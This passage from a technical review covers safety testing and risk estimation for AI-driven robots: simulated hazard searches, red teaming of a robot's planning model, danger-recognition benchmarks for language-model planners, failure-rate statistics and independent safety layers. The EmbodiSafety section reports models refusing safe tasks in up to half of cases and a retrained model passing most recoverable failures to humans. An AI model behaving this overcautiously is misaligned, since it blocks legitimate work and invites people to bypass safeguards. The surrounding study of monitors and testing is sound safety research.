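F is the estimated collision force and F_max is the limit for the body part that is hit. A fast robot half a metre away scores 0.61, one at ten centimetres scores 0.90, and any fast contact scores more than 1. Huck and colleagues counted a run as hazardous if it scored above 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70 percent of the force limit.

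Finally, the program takes the highest-scoring sequences still below 1.7 and varies the walking speed and placement, with about eight tries for each, to raise the score.

To test the method, they planted safety flaws in the simulated workplace and compared the guided search with a random one. The table gives averages over ten tests.

| Simulation runs allowed | Hazardous behaviours, random search | Hazardous behaviours, guided search | Average slips, random | Average slips, guided |
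|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

With 300 runs, the guided search found no more hazards than the unguided one, but with 500 it found clearly more. The way the program divided its runs may explain this. With 300, it used 180 on the first pass and never tried 86 of the 266 sequences. With 500, it tried them all and had 234 runs left for making the dangerous ones worse. A real job would rarely allow the program to try every sequence, because seven actions and ten steps already give 282 million before it removes the impossible ones. Even with 300 runs, though, the guided search found hazards that were closer to normal work, and a hazard that takes two slips is probably more urgent than one that takes four.

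A companion paper, *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), dropped the fixed workflow. Its simulated person combines six ways of walking with six ways of holding the upper body, and the algorithm receives a reward for provoking a dangerous collision. Colleagues who had not worked on the method built six workplaces, each with one flaw. In one, stepping on a safety mat stops the robot, but the mat is too narrow, so a person can walk round it and reach behind the fence.

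In 60 tests, ten per workplace, the learning search missed the flaw once and a random search missed it seven times. The learning search's one miss was at the narrow mat, where it found a collision slightly too mild to count and kept returning to it.

Both methods assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human behaviour. This is reasonable for the pre-programmed arms that Huck and colleagues had in mind, but not for a machine whose learned component may produce a different reaction on the next run.

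### Language models as scenario writers

A list of four actions, or even 36, leaves out most of what people do in a warehouse. In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 invent the behaviour instead. They worked with PAL Robotics, a Spanish manufacturer, on a simulated version of its current warehouse vehicle. The model receives a labelled map, the vehicle's route and a requirement that the test should make the vehicle break, such as keeping a safe distance. It then writes a situation and assigns jobs and paths to two simulated workers. After each run, it receives information about how close the vehicle came to the workers and revises their behaviour, up to four times.

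The model produced more collisions on all five routes when it had feedback and memory than when it had neither. On a route that passes close to stacked boxes, the average number of times the vehicle hit a person rose from 0.7 to 8.0. On another route, it rose only from 1.2 to 1.3.

The feedback also narrowed the search. When the goal was a collision, the movements of people and vehicle varied less on every route, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the unguided version sometimes found rare edge cases that the guided one missed. Their distance score may be part of the reason. It averages over the whole run, so a worker who strolls beside the vehicle for a minute can score as more dangerous than one who steps out from behind a shelf at the last moment. PAL Robotics still plans to use the tool, which seems right because it finds collisions that the company can replay and fix.

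Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, run the whole loop on a laptop. One small language model writes obstacle layouts and a second criticises them. After the simulation, the program either varies a layout that caused trouble or prompts for something new. The robot had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order. Because its behaviour varies between runs, the team simulated each layout 50 times, for a total of 25,600 runs per method.

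The language model's layouts led to more collisions and more failed tasks than random ones did. In the worst layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, the robot collided 89 times over 50 runs and timed out in 15 of them. The robot cannot recognise that it is boxed in, so it keeps trying until time runs out or it shoves an obstacle aside. Nobody specified the shoving, and it would be serious if the obstacle were a crouching worker. However, the simulation had no people, and nothing except the robot moved on its own. Some layouts also had more than the ten obstacles allowed, and a failure outside the operating conditions is weaker evidence against the design.

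Random layouts covered the floor more evenly, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. That matches what Wu and colleagues found with people in the scene. There is less evidence for the humanoid. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, mentions work by Weng and colleagues that samples scenarios to characterise the safety of legged robots.

### Red teaming with a robot's reasoning system

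In security work, a red team plays the attacker so that the defending blue team can find its own weaknesses. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, apply the idea to what a robot knows about its surroundings. The exercise is meant to find what is missing from the model the robot plans with, which is made of states, such as "person in the aisle", and actions, such as "drive to the workstation".

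Each round has three stages. The red team first lists every combination of a state, an action and the state that follows, so that the blue team can rule out impossible ones and prepare for unlikely ones. The red team then challenges the assumptions behind each action. For the factory vehicle, it might question whether the aisle is clear before the vehicle sets off, and whether the load is still on board when the vehicle arrives. Finally, it asks the blue team open questions, such as whether independent sources list failures in this field.

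The experiment involved fewer people than the name suggests. The red team was a scripted chatbot with minimal human input. The blue team was ChatGPT and one of the researchers, who narrowed ChatGPT's suggestions to between two and five at each stage. ChatGPT generated every new state and action.

They ran five rounds in each of eight settings, which included a lunar habitat, house cleaning, vehicle maintenance and two film plots. They then set 50 planning tasks for each, with failures taken from independent documents. An ordinary planning program using the improved models solved 350 of the 400 tasks. It solved all 50 in home assembly and repair, but only 32 in the setting where a robot protects people from a nuclear missile.

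Taking the failures from outside documents was a good choice, because it kept the test separate from the conversation that produced the model. But no group of engineers analyzed the same settings with an ordinary method, so the result does not show whether red teaming works better than a HAZOP.

Two NASA robots then carried out 12 trials. One handled the hazard correctly in all seven of its trials in a simulated lunar habitat. The other, the humanoid Valkyrie, did so in three of its five trials in a household setting. The failures occurred because a colour-based detector missed hazards when the lighting changed. The robots responded correctly to every hazard they detected, so the red teaming had prepared them even for the hazards they missed.

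In a longer test on a Mars mission, the suggestions began to repeat around the sixth round. Sheetz and colleagues take this as a sign that the model by then contained enough information to plan safely with a high success rate, but it might equally mean that the scripted questioner had no new questions left.

### Do the planning models recognise danger?

A language model may choose the steps a humanoid takes to carry out a spoken instruction. Engineers then need to know whether the model detects the danger in an ordinary request.

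EAIRiskBench (2024), now called EARBench, was an early test of this. It has 2,636 cases, but their scenes don't change as the robot acts. The dangers in *ASIMOV-2.0*, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), come from injury reports at about 100 American hospitals. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, the models did better at understanding danger in text than in video and reasoned poorly about the limits of a particular robot body. Small models that can run on the robot did worse than large ones in a data centre.

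Later tests evaluate the plan itself. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to plan tasks such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but endangers the child, while putting it in a drawer completes the task safely. The researchers used fixed rules, rather than another AI, to identify dangerous plans. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but produced a dangerous one for more than 28 percent.

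Among 18 open models of very different sizes, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, but the share that avoided danger only from 38 to 57 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the two multiply almost exactly:

share of tasks completed safely ≈ share completed × share that avoids danger

Suppose a model avoids danger half the time, and the share of tasks it completes rises from 50 to 100 percent. Its safe completions double from 25 to 50 percent of tasks, and so do its dangerous ones. A better planner can therefore score higher on safety while giving a robot a larger number of dangerous plans.

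Models have particular trouble with dangers that depend on the position of objects. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests them in simulated households, where a robot may have to take an object off a box before moving the box. Seven models completed between 52 and 73 percent of such tasks, but only 16 to 40 percent safely. In matched tasks without this kind of danger, they completed 83 to 94 percent, and the best model completed 91 percent safely.

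The newest scores come from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026). It has 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places, shown as single images or short sequences. The model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure or call a human. To pass, it must choose correctly, identify the danger and propose a workable next action. The two leading models scored as follows, in percent.

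| | Claude Opus 5.5, images | Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | GPT-6 Astra, images | GPT-6 Astra, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kind of response | 72.6 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| ...and identified the danger | 69.6 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 65.6 |
| ...and proposed a workable action | 56.1 | 61.5 | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Went ahead when it should not have | 4.6 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Held back on a safe task | 49.2 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 26.3 |

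Both models rarely went straight ahead when they should not have, and some of the lost marks came from excessive caution, so a score of 56 percent does not mean that the other 44 percent of answers would hurt someone. Excessive caution is also a problem, because co-workers have a reason to bypass a safeguard that holds up four safe jobs in ten.

After their first choice of response, these models fail most often when they must deal with a danger they have identified. In the sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed the wrong handling in 27.1 percent of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the danger. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 20.2 percent. The pass mark was lenient, since a model needed to cover only half of the precautions in the reference answer.

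Training on such tasks can raise the score in an unhelpful way. When Cui and colleagues retrained a small model, its full score on sequences rose from 13.1 to 27.4 percent, but the share of recoverable failures it handed to a human also rose, from 7.1 to 55.6 percent.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a search on the factory vehicle runs for a week and finds no collision. The planted flaws allow a rough calculation of how reassuring that is. At the narrow safety mat, the learning search missed the flaw in one test out of ten. If an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a flaw of this kind exists, a clean search lowers that chance to

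(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

Ten tests are too few to estimate the 0.1 precisely, but a drop from 50 to 9 percent is well worth having. That drop applies only to flaws that the simulation can reproduce. The search always misses any other flaw, so the 0.1 becomes 1 and the engineer's estimate stays at 50 percent.

Simulations leave out a great deal. The simulated person at the safety mat acts for only 1.6 seconds per run, which is long enough to walk about two and a half metres or reach round a fence, but not to learn over several months that the vehicle always yields. In the parts-delivery example, the worker never strays from the expected walking path. If the harvester's simulator contains only standing trees, no run will include a bent one. The score also misses some dangers because a robot moving slower than 250 millimetres per second always scores zero, so the search could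 never identify a slow arm that traps a hand against the table.

Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025), in *LiHRA*, doubt that anyone can realistically simulate a whole work process, including human behaviour, so they recorded a real robot arm and a real person in six scenes, three of which end in a collision. Recordings like these could help check whether simulated collisions resemble real ones. But they last only about seven minutes in total, and all the collisions were scripted.

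Simulations also leave out what happens after a failure. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots with AI, points out that resetting a simulation does not demonstrate physical recovery. Unlike a simulated vehicle, which starts again when it gets stuck, a real one has to get out of the aisle while people squeeze past it.

The tests of planning models are similarly limited, because they include only dangers that a person or a language model wrote down. A perfect score would show only that a model can handle those dangers. *EmbodiSafety* also uses generated pictures and written answers, so no robot had to carry out the action that the model proposed.

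Simulation can also report collisions that could not happen in the real workplace, so Huck and colleagues want a person to replay each one and decide whether it is possible. These errors are easy to correct. If the person confirms a collision, it is good evidence of a real problem, whatever else the simulator leaves out.

When a search finds no dangerous situations, that result is only as trustworthy as the search's ability to find flaws the engineers already know about. Engineers can test this by planting flaws, for example by narrowing a safety mat or dressing a simulated worker in clothing that is new to the vehicle, and checking whether the search finds them. Huck and colleagues planted flaws in 2021. Later studies of searches that use language models compared the number of failures found with the number found by simpler searches but planted no flaws, so nobody knows how often these searches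 miss a danger.

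## Estimating risk without a failure history

A simulation search can show that the factory vehicle will hit a worker at a blind corner, but not how often this will happen in a real factory. Risk estimation needs that frequency, which the designer can look up in accident records for an established type of machine. Shutske's *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* describes a chicken-and-egg problem with new machines. Assessors rely on past injuries, but a machine that nobody has used has no injury record.

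### From injury to required reliability

For a safety function, the designer can start from a different question, which is how reliable the function has to be, given what happens if it fails. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, takes this approach. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to the standard's 2015 edition from the German accident insurers' association, explains the procedure. The designer imagines the machine without the safety function and makes three judgements:

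- **Severity.** An injury is slight if it normally heals, and serious if it is irreversible or fatal.
- **Exposure.** It is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. Otherwise it is rare, as long as they spend no more than a twentieth of the operating time there.
- **Avoidance.** The designer asks whether a person could notice the danger and get out of the way. Only physical escape counts, because the controls may be the part that has failed.

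The answers lead to one of five performance levels, each with a range of permitted dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Judgements that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Slight injury, and either rare exposure but hard to avoid, or frequent exposure but avoidable |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Slight injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
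| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Serious injury, and either rare exposure but hard to avoid, or frequent exposure but avoidable |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Serious injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid |

The factory vehicle can crush somebody when loaded, and workers cross the aisle every few minutes. The function that stops it for a person therefore needs level d where workers have room to step aside, and level e where a rack leaves them nowhere to go. If the designer caps the speed so that contact causes only bruises, level b or c is enough.

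Level d means at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is 114 years of continuous running. A dangerous failure here is one that would leave the safety function not working if somebody needed it, so most such failures would injure nobody. The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so the designer adds up the failure rates of the parts. A scanner at 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a controller at 1 × 10⁻⁷ and brakes at 3 × 10⁻⁷ add up to 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d.

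Accident history can affect the required level in only one way. If comparable machines have had few accidents, the designer may lower the level by one step, but not below the level those machines already have, since that level may be the reason for their good record. In DGUV's example, paper-cutting guillotines have few accidents, but existing ones have level e, so a new one needs level e too. The designer of a new kind of machine has no comparable machines to cite and should not lower the level on this basis.

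### Why a learned component has no fixed failure rate

The figures for scanners and brakes describe parts that fail at random. ISO's 2026 report on calculating these figures uses models in which each part fails at a constant rate. Software does not fail this way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls software failures systematic and gives the example of two parts of a program wrongly changing the same variable at the same moment. Counting such failures as if they were random does little to reveal the design fault that causes them.

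DGUV warns that even the best failure figures are of no benefit if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. ISO 13849-1 allows for this by requiring careful development as well as a low failure rate. Civil aviation guidelines go further and deliberately set no failure probabilities for software (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*).

A learned component that has finished training is about as systematic as software gets. If it receives exactly the same image twice, it makes the same mistake twice. Pai shows that it can still have a probability of failure, because the images themselves arrive unpredictably:

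probability of failure = the sum, over all inputs the component gets wrong, of how often each one occurs

How often an input occurs depends on the site. Suppose the vehicle's camera software misses one crouching worker in ten and never misses anyone else. In a factory where the vehicle meets a crouching worker once every 10,000 hours, it misses a person about once every 100,000 hours. Then the maintenance team starts doing floor-level repairs in the aisle, and the vehicle meets a crouching worker every ten hours. With the same software, it now misses a person about once every 100 hours, a thousand times as often.

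Combining several images can make a component look better than it is. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs as they taxi. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign if its network detects the sign in at least six. The target is to miss fewer than two signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If the network has a 10 percent chance of missing the sign in each image, independently of the others, the chance that it misses the sign in seven or more images is about 5 in 100,000, well within the target.

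Pai gives a reason for treating the images as independent, but if the network misses a sign once, perhaps because of glare, it may well miss it again a fraction of a second later. In the extreme case, the network misses the same sign in all 12 images or in none, and the chance of missing the sign is 10 percent, about 2,000 times higher than if the images were independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with detecting cars by laser, cautiously counts a whole recorded sequence as one sample unless somebody has shown that its images are independent. It also calls for a separate target for missed objects, because a threshold chosen to limit false detections does not limit misses.

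Standards bodies have begun to write guidance for AI. Voting closed in April 2026 on a draft set of worked examples for ISO/IEC's functional safety specification, *Artificial intelligence*.

### Scores in place of rates

Without a failure rate, a team can score each failure by judgement. The *risk priority number* multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection. Each score usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. Chambers uses this number in the FMECA worksheet for the small driverless flatbed.

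| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Failing to settle on a route | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Hostile attack on the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

A team that worked down this list would reach the attack, the most severe failure, last. That might be reasonable if attacks are rare, but the occurrence score of 2 is a guess. Raising it to 4 brings the total to 320 and moves the attack from the bottom of the list to the top. Two sensible engineers could easily differ by that much, particularly on a machine with no failure history.

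Multiplying the scores is also hard to justify because they are ranks. A severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a severity of 5, and nobody has established that an occurrence of 4 is twice as frequent as a 2. A failure scored 4 × 5 × 8, perhaps a fairly common bruise, also comes to 160 and so gets the same priority as the attack.

The worksheet is only conceptual, so readers should not rely much on these particular numbers. The scores can still help a team explain its reasoning, provided that the team considers severity before the total. Acting on everything with a severity of 9 or 10 would address both the misread surroundings and the attack.

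### Multiplying protection layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) uses probabilities instead of the ranks used in the priority number. A protection layer is a safeguard that should be able to stop the accident even if all the others fail. The analyst estimates how often the initial error occurs, then multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failing when needed.

In Chambers's first scenario, drift causes a navigation error once in ten years. Four layers stand between that error and a collision.

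| Layer | Chance of failing when needed | Chambers's assessment of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector that puts the vehicle into a safe state | 0.1 | May fail together with the main AI if both trained on similar data |
| Remote override | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and reaction time |
| Second collision-avoidance system, using lidar (laser ranging) | 0.01 | A different sensor and software design make shared failures less likely |
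| Hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

The expected number of collisions a year is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million years, ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁵.

This multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. Chambers concludes that analysts cannot assume this, and the right-hand column gives some of the reasons. The result does not account for dependence between layers, which can change it by a large amount. The dependence figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

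Suppose the lidar system fails in half the cases in which the anomaly detector fails, because the same change in the factory confuses both. The 0.01 becomes 0.5, and the result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

which is five times the target. Now suppose that the remote override and the emergency stop both depend on the same person noticing the problem. The emergency stop is independent of the AI, as Chambers records, but somebody still has to press it. If that person is looking elsewhere, both layers fail together, so the analyst may count only one of them:

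0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The vehicle has the same four layers as before, and the expected number of collisions is 500 times higher.

The 0.5 is inconsistent with a lidar failure rate of 1 percent, because a lidar system that failed in half of the detector's failures would have a failure rate of at least 5 percent. If the dependence is that strong, the 0.01 must be wrong for this scenario. It could easily be wrong, since a manufacturer would probably measure it under ordinary conditions, and drift means that conditions have changed. If the 0.01 does hold, the worst case is that every lidar failure coincides with a detector failure. With the two human layers still independent, the result is then 10⁻⁵, which equals the target and leaves no safety margin.

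The starting frequency matters just as much. In Chambers's second scenario, a person steps unexpectedly into the vehicle's path once in ten years, which gives 10⁻⁷ collisions a year against a target of 10⁻⁶. That frequency may cover only the cases that would otherwise end in a collision. But if an analyst used the same frequency for a busy aisle where somebody steps in front of the vehicle every week, the true collision rate would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, fifty times the target, even if every layer were independent.

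### How often safeguards fail together

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause. ISO 13849-1 addresses it with a points system for eight types of countermeasure, and a design needs at least 65 points out of 100. DGUV's examples of shared causes are contamination, overheating and short circuits. These are quite different from a shared gap in training data, which could cause two neural networks to miss the same crouching worker.

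Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a simple formula for two detectors. If each fails with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 100. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If the correlation is 0.6, this happens about once in 165, so the second detector catches only about 40 percent of the people the first one misses.

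A correlation of 0.6 is in line with experiments on pairs of neural networks that learned to classify handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks trained on the same images, their errors had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations only to between 0.57 and 0.66, and changing the network's design made almost no difference. Using different views of the same object, to represent different sensors, helped more, but the errors were still too closely related to count as independent.

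The study used small networks and toy pictures and is five years old, but later evidence from a quite different task points the same way. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five language models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their successes and failures. So if a humanoid's developer used one language model to check another's plans, the second model would catch some of the errors, but fewer than multiplying the two models' error rates would suggest.

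Physically different sensors are a better basis for assuming independent failures, but they don't guarantee independence. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, but a calibration fault can misalign the sensors while each still appears to work normally. Software can also delay or freeze the data before the vehicle combines it. For driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses two perception channels that don't communicate and tests whether their errors are related. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still cause errors in both. The safety argument relies on at least one channel detecting the bad weather and raising a fault, which is reasonable to expect in thick fog but less so in light snow.

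Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing the correlation to be low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. Without that data, an analyst would do better to count two learned layers as one. The case for counting a layer separately is much stronger if it is a conventional safety scanner with fixed rules, like the one in Chambers's second scenario.

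### What hours without a failure prove

Direct testing avoids all these assumptions about layers. Suppose a machine has the same small chance r of a dangerous failure in every hour. The chance that it works for n hours without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. So after n hours with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

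*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95 percent means a clean record this long would occur at most 5 percent of the time if the true rate were above the bound. This is easily confused with a 95 percent chance that the machine is safe enough, which also depends on how safe the machine was thought likely to be before the test.

If a robot arm works single shifts for a year, about 2,000 hours, and injures nobody, the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate is about 3/2,000 per hour, or one injury every 667 hours. A year without injuries is therefore compatible with an average of one injury every four months.

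Showing that a function fails less than once in a million hours, the upper limit of level d, takes 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 50 vehicles, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need 15 years. If one failure occurs during that time, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the fleet needs nearly 24 years. The demands are even greater for cars. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated in 2021 that proving a car's perception safer than a human driver by direct testing would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. At German minimum wages, the labelling alone would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual output. Automatic labelling would presumably cost less, but someone would then have to show that the labels were correct.

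Shutske regards hours without an injury as a start and wants manufacturers to also record what the machine encountered, how its safety functions responded, and where it had close calls. Manufacturers could pool these records anonymously by type of work and sensor, for example for tractors that till soil using lidar. Close calls are more common than injuries, so recording them would reveal problems sooner. The records would also show whether a machine worked 10,000 hours without an injury in a busy farmyard or in an empty field.

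### Estimating what the log has missed

A log of situations also allows an estimate of how many situations are still missing from it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea, so it is known as the *Good–Turing estimate*:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / events observed

Suppose the factory vehicle logs 1,000 encounters and engineers sort them by kind. Many are ordinary, such as a person crossing ahead or a pallet left in the aisle. Thirty kinds appear only once, among them a worker kneeling to tie a shoelace and a balloon drifting at sensor height. The next encounter then has about a 30/1,000, or 3 percent, chance of being a kind not yet in the log.

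When each of the 1,000 encounters in the log is compared with the other 999, exactly 30 have no match of the same kind. If the next encounter comes from the same mixture, it should be new about 3% of the time. With only 30 such cases, the estimate could easily be off by a percentage point.

Unlike the rule of three, this estimate does not require waiting for an accident. It measures how often new situations occur, not how dangerous they are, but it can still be used to show how demanding a safety target is. If the vehicle has ten encounters an hour and 3 percent are new, it meets a new situation about every three hours. To keep collisions from new situations below one in a million hours, no more than about one new situation in 300,000 may end in a collision. Testing a learned component on a few thousand unusual scenes could not demonstrate a rate that low.

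The result also depends on how finely engineers sort the encounters. If they file the shoelace encounter under "person in aisle", one of the thirty disappears and the vehicle's record of its surroundings looks more complete. The problem is worse when the vehicle does the sorting. If it mistakes the kneeling worker for a box, it records another box, and the encounter engineers most need to know about never counts as new.

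### Adding earlier evidence cautiously

The developers of a new vehicle have tested it and may have built similar ones. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test hours. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for how reliable the vehicle might be, and updates it as results come in. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that convenient assumptions about the prior "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

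*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks less of the assessor. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target, and the method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive such a result for software that makes separate decisions. After n decisions without a failure, the lowest confidence that the failure probability is no more than b is

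a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Here, a is the assessor's earlier confidence that the failure probability is no more than a stricter target, t. In this worst case, a good vehicle only just meets t and a bad one is only just worse than b, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible.

The arithmetic is nearly the same for hours as for decisions when failures are rare. The table shows how long the vehicle must run without failure to reach 95 percent confidence, with b set at one failure in a million hours and t at one in 10 million.

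| Confidence before testing that the vehicle meets the stricter target | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the testing by three quarters. The last row shows a danger in this, because an assessor who is confident enough at the start need not test at all. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing this confidence on independent tests, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems, and using formal interviews to turn experts' judgements into probabilities. Being 90 percent confident in a rate ten times better than required may be easy to defend for a brake controller, but it is hard to see what evidence would justify it for a learned component that is about to be used in a real factory for the first time.

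Knowing how a monitor failed can make it harder to regain confidence in it than knowing only that it failed. A monitor that decides whether a vehicle may proceed can fail by stopping the vehicle needlessly or by letting it drive at a person. An assessor who knows only that one failure has occurred can regain 95 percent confidence in the monitor after enough further decisions without one. An assessor who starts with the same beliefs but knows which kind of failure it was may never regain it. Those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor almost never fails in that way, so under the least favourable prior consistent with them, one such failure is decisive evidence that the monitor is bad.

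Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure. Assessors should log which kind of failure occurred, because omitting this detail can make a machine look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad found that this can happen even when the assessor tries to use the less detailed data cautiously.

Where data are too thin for any of these methods, Bass and Weber (2024), in *Toward Risk Frameworks for Autonomous Systems*, recommend comparing the new risk with one that people already accept. For the factory vehicle, the obvious comparison is a forklift truck with a driver. This comparison is reasonable but limited, because a driver recognises a crouching worker, so the forklift's accident record is weak evidence about the errors that matter most. Bass and Weber also argue that an uncertain risk is not necessarily a high one, and that limited use with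 safeguards can provide the missing data. Bishop and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad summarise, have worked out the statistics for this approach, in which a manufacturer deploys a machine in stages and each stage without failures supports a somewhat larger one.

### When the machine or the people adapt

All these estimates depend on the future resembling the past. The rule of three requires a constant failure rate, Good–Turing requires the next encounter to come from the same mixture as the logged ones, and the Bayesian formula requires both the software and its conditions to stay the same. Salako and Muhammad accept that decisions made moments apart are not really independent. They also count only decisions made under one defined set of conditions, such as a given range of speeds in dry daylight with one version of the software.

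Software updates regularly break the first of these assumptions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the version that was tested. If the fleet of 50 vehicles receives an update every three months, each version accumulates 50,000 hours. Even with no failures, the upper bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, sixty times the limit for level d, and the count of hours restarts with the next update. A machine that learns while it works may never run the same version long enough to accumulate a useful number of hours.

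Statisticians have looked for ways to use evidence from before an update to assess a system after it. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that does this for vehicles, assuming the update is an improvement. That assumption is reasonable for a bug fix but less safe after retraining, which can improve a network's average performance while making it worse at recognising people who crouch.

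People's behavior also changes, even when the software doesn't. Once workers have learned to step in front of the vehicle to make it wait, its accident-free record from when they kept their distance is no longer good evidence that it is safe.

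## Limiting harm whatever the AI decides

Designers can't easily predict how often a learned component will make a mistake, so many try to make its mistakes harmless. They put a separate safety layer between the learned component and the motors. The layer measures a few simple things, such as the machine's speed and the distance to the nearest object. When one of them crosses a limit, the layer slows or stops the machine, whatever the AI has commanded.

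### A layer that works when the AI is wrong

Suppose the factory vehicle's learned planner sets a speed of 1.5 metres per second along an aisle. A small safety computer compares this command with readings from a laser scanner and the wheel sensors. It can pass the command on, lower the speed, or cut the drive and apply the brakes. Its rules are few enough for an engineer to verify every one, and the planner cannot change them.

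Robot arms often use two zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a horizontally mounted laser scanner monitors a protective field close to the robot and a warning field around it. If d is the distance to the nearest person, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field, the robot runs at a share s of its normal speed:

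- s = 0 if d is less than d₀
- s = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀) if d is between d₀ and d₁
- s = 1 if d is more than d₁

With the edges at 1 and 3 metres, a person 2 metres away halves the robot's speed.

The assessor no longer has to work out why the AI might drive at someone, or how often. Suppose the planner steers the vehicle straight at a worker once an hour. The vehicle hits the worker only if the safety layer has already failed. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the layer meets that limit and technicians repair it after each failure, there will be at most about one such collision in a million hours. The figure would be the same if the planner made the mistake every minute. If engineers retrain the planner but nobody changes the layer, the layer's earlier test hours still count.

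In return, the assessor has to prove several things about the layer. Its sensors must detect people on every side they can approach from, including people who are kneeling or leaning over. The machine must stop within the assumed time even with its heaviest load and worn brakes. The learned component must be unable to alter the limits, switch off the scanner or slow down the computer that does the checking. The machine must also be safe to stand next to once it has stopped.

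The third of these is easy to get wrong. In Negri's *Runtime Safety Engineering*, the warehouse vehicle's original design puts both the proximity check and the AI perception inside the navigation controller. An assessor would want to know whether the two share a processor, because an overload could then delay both.

### How far away a person has to be

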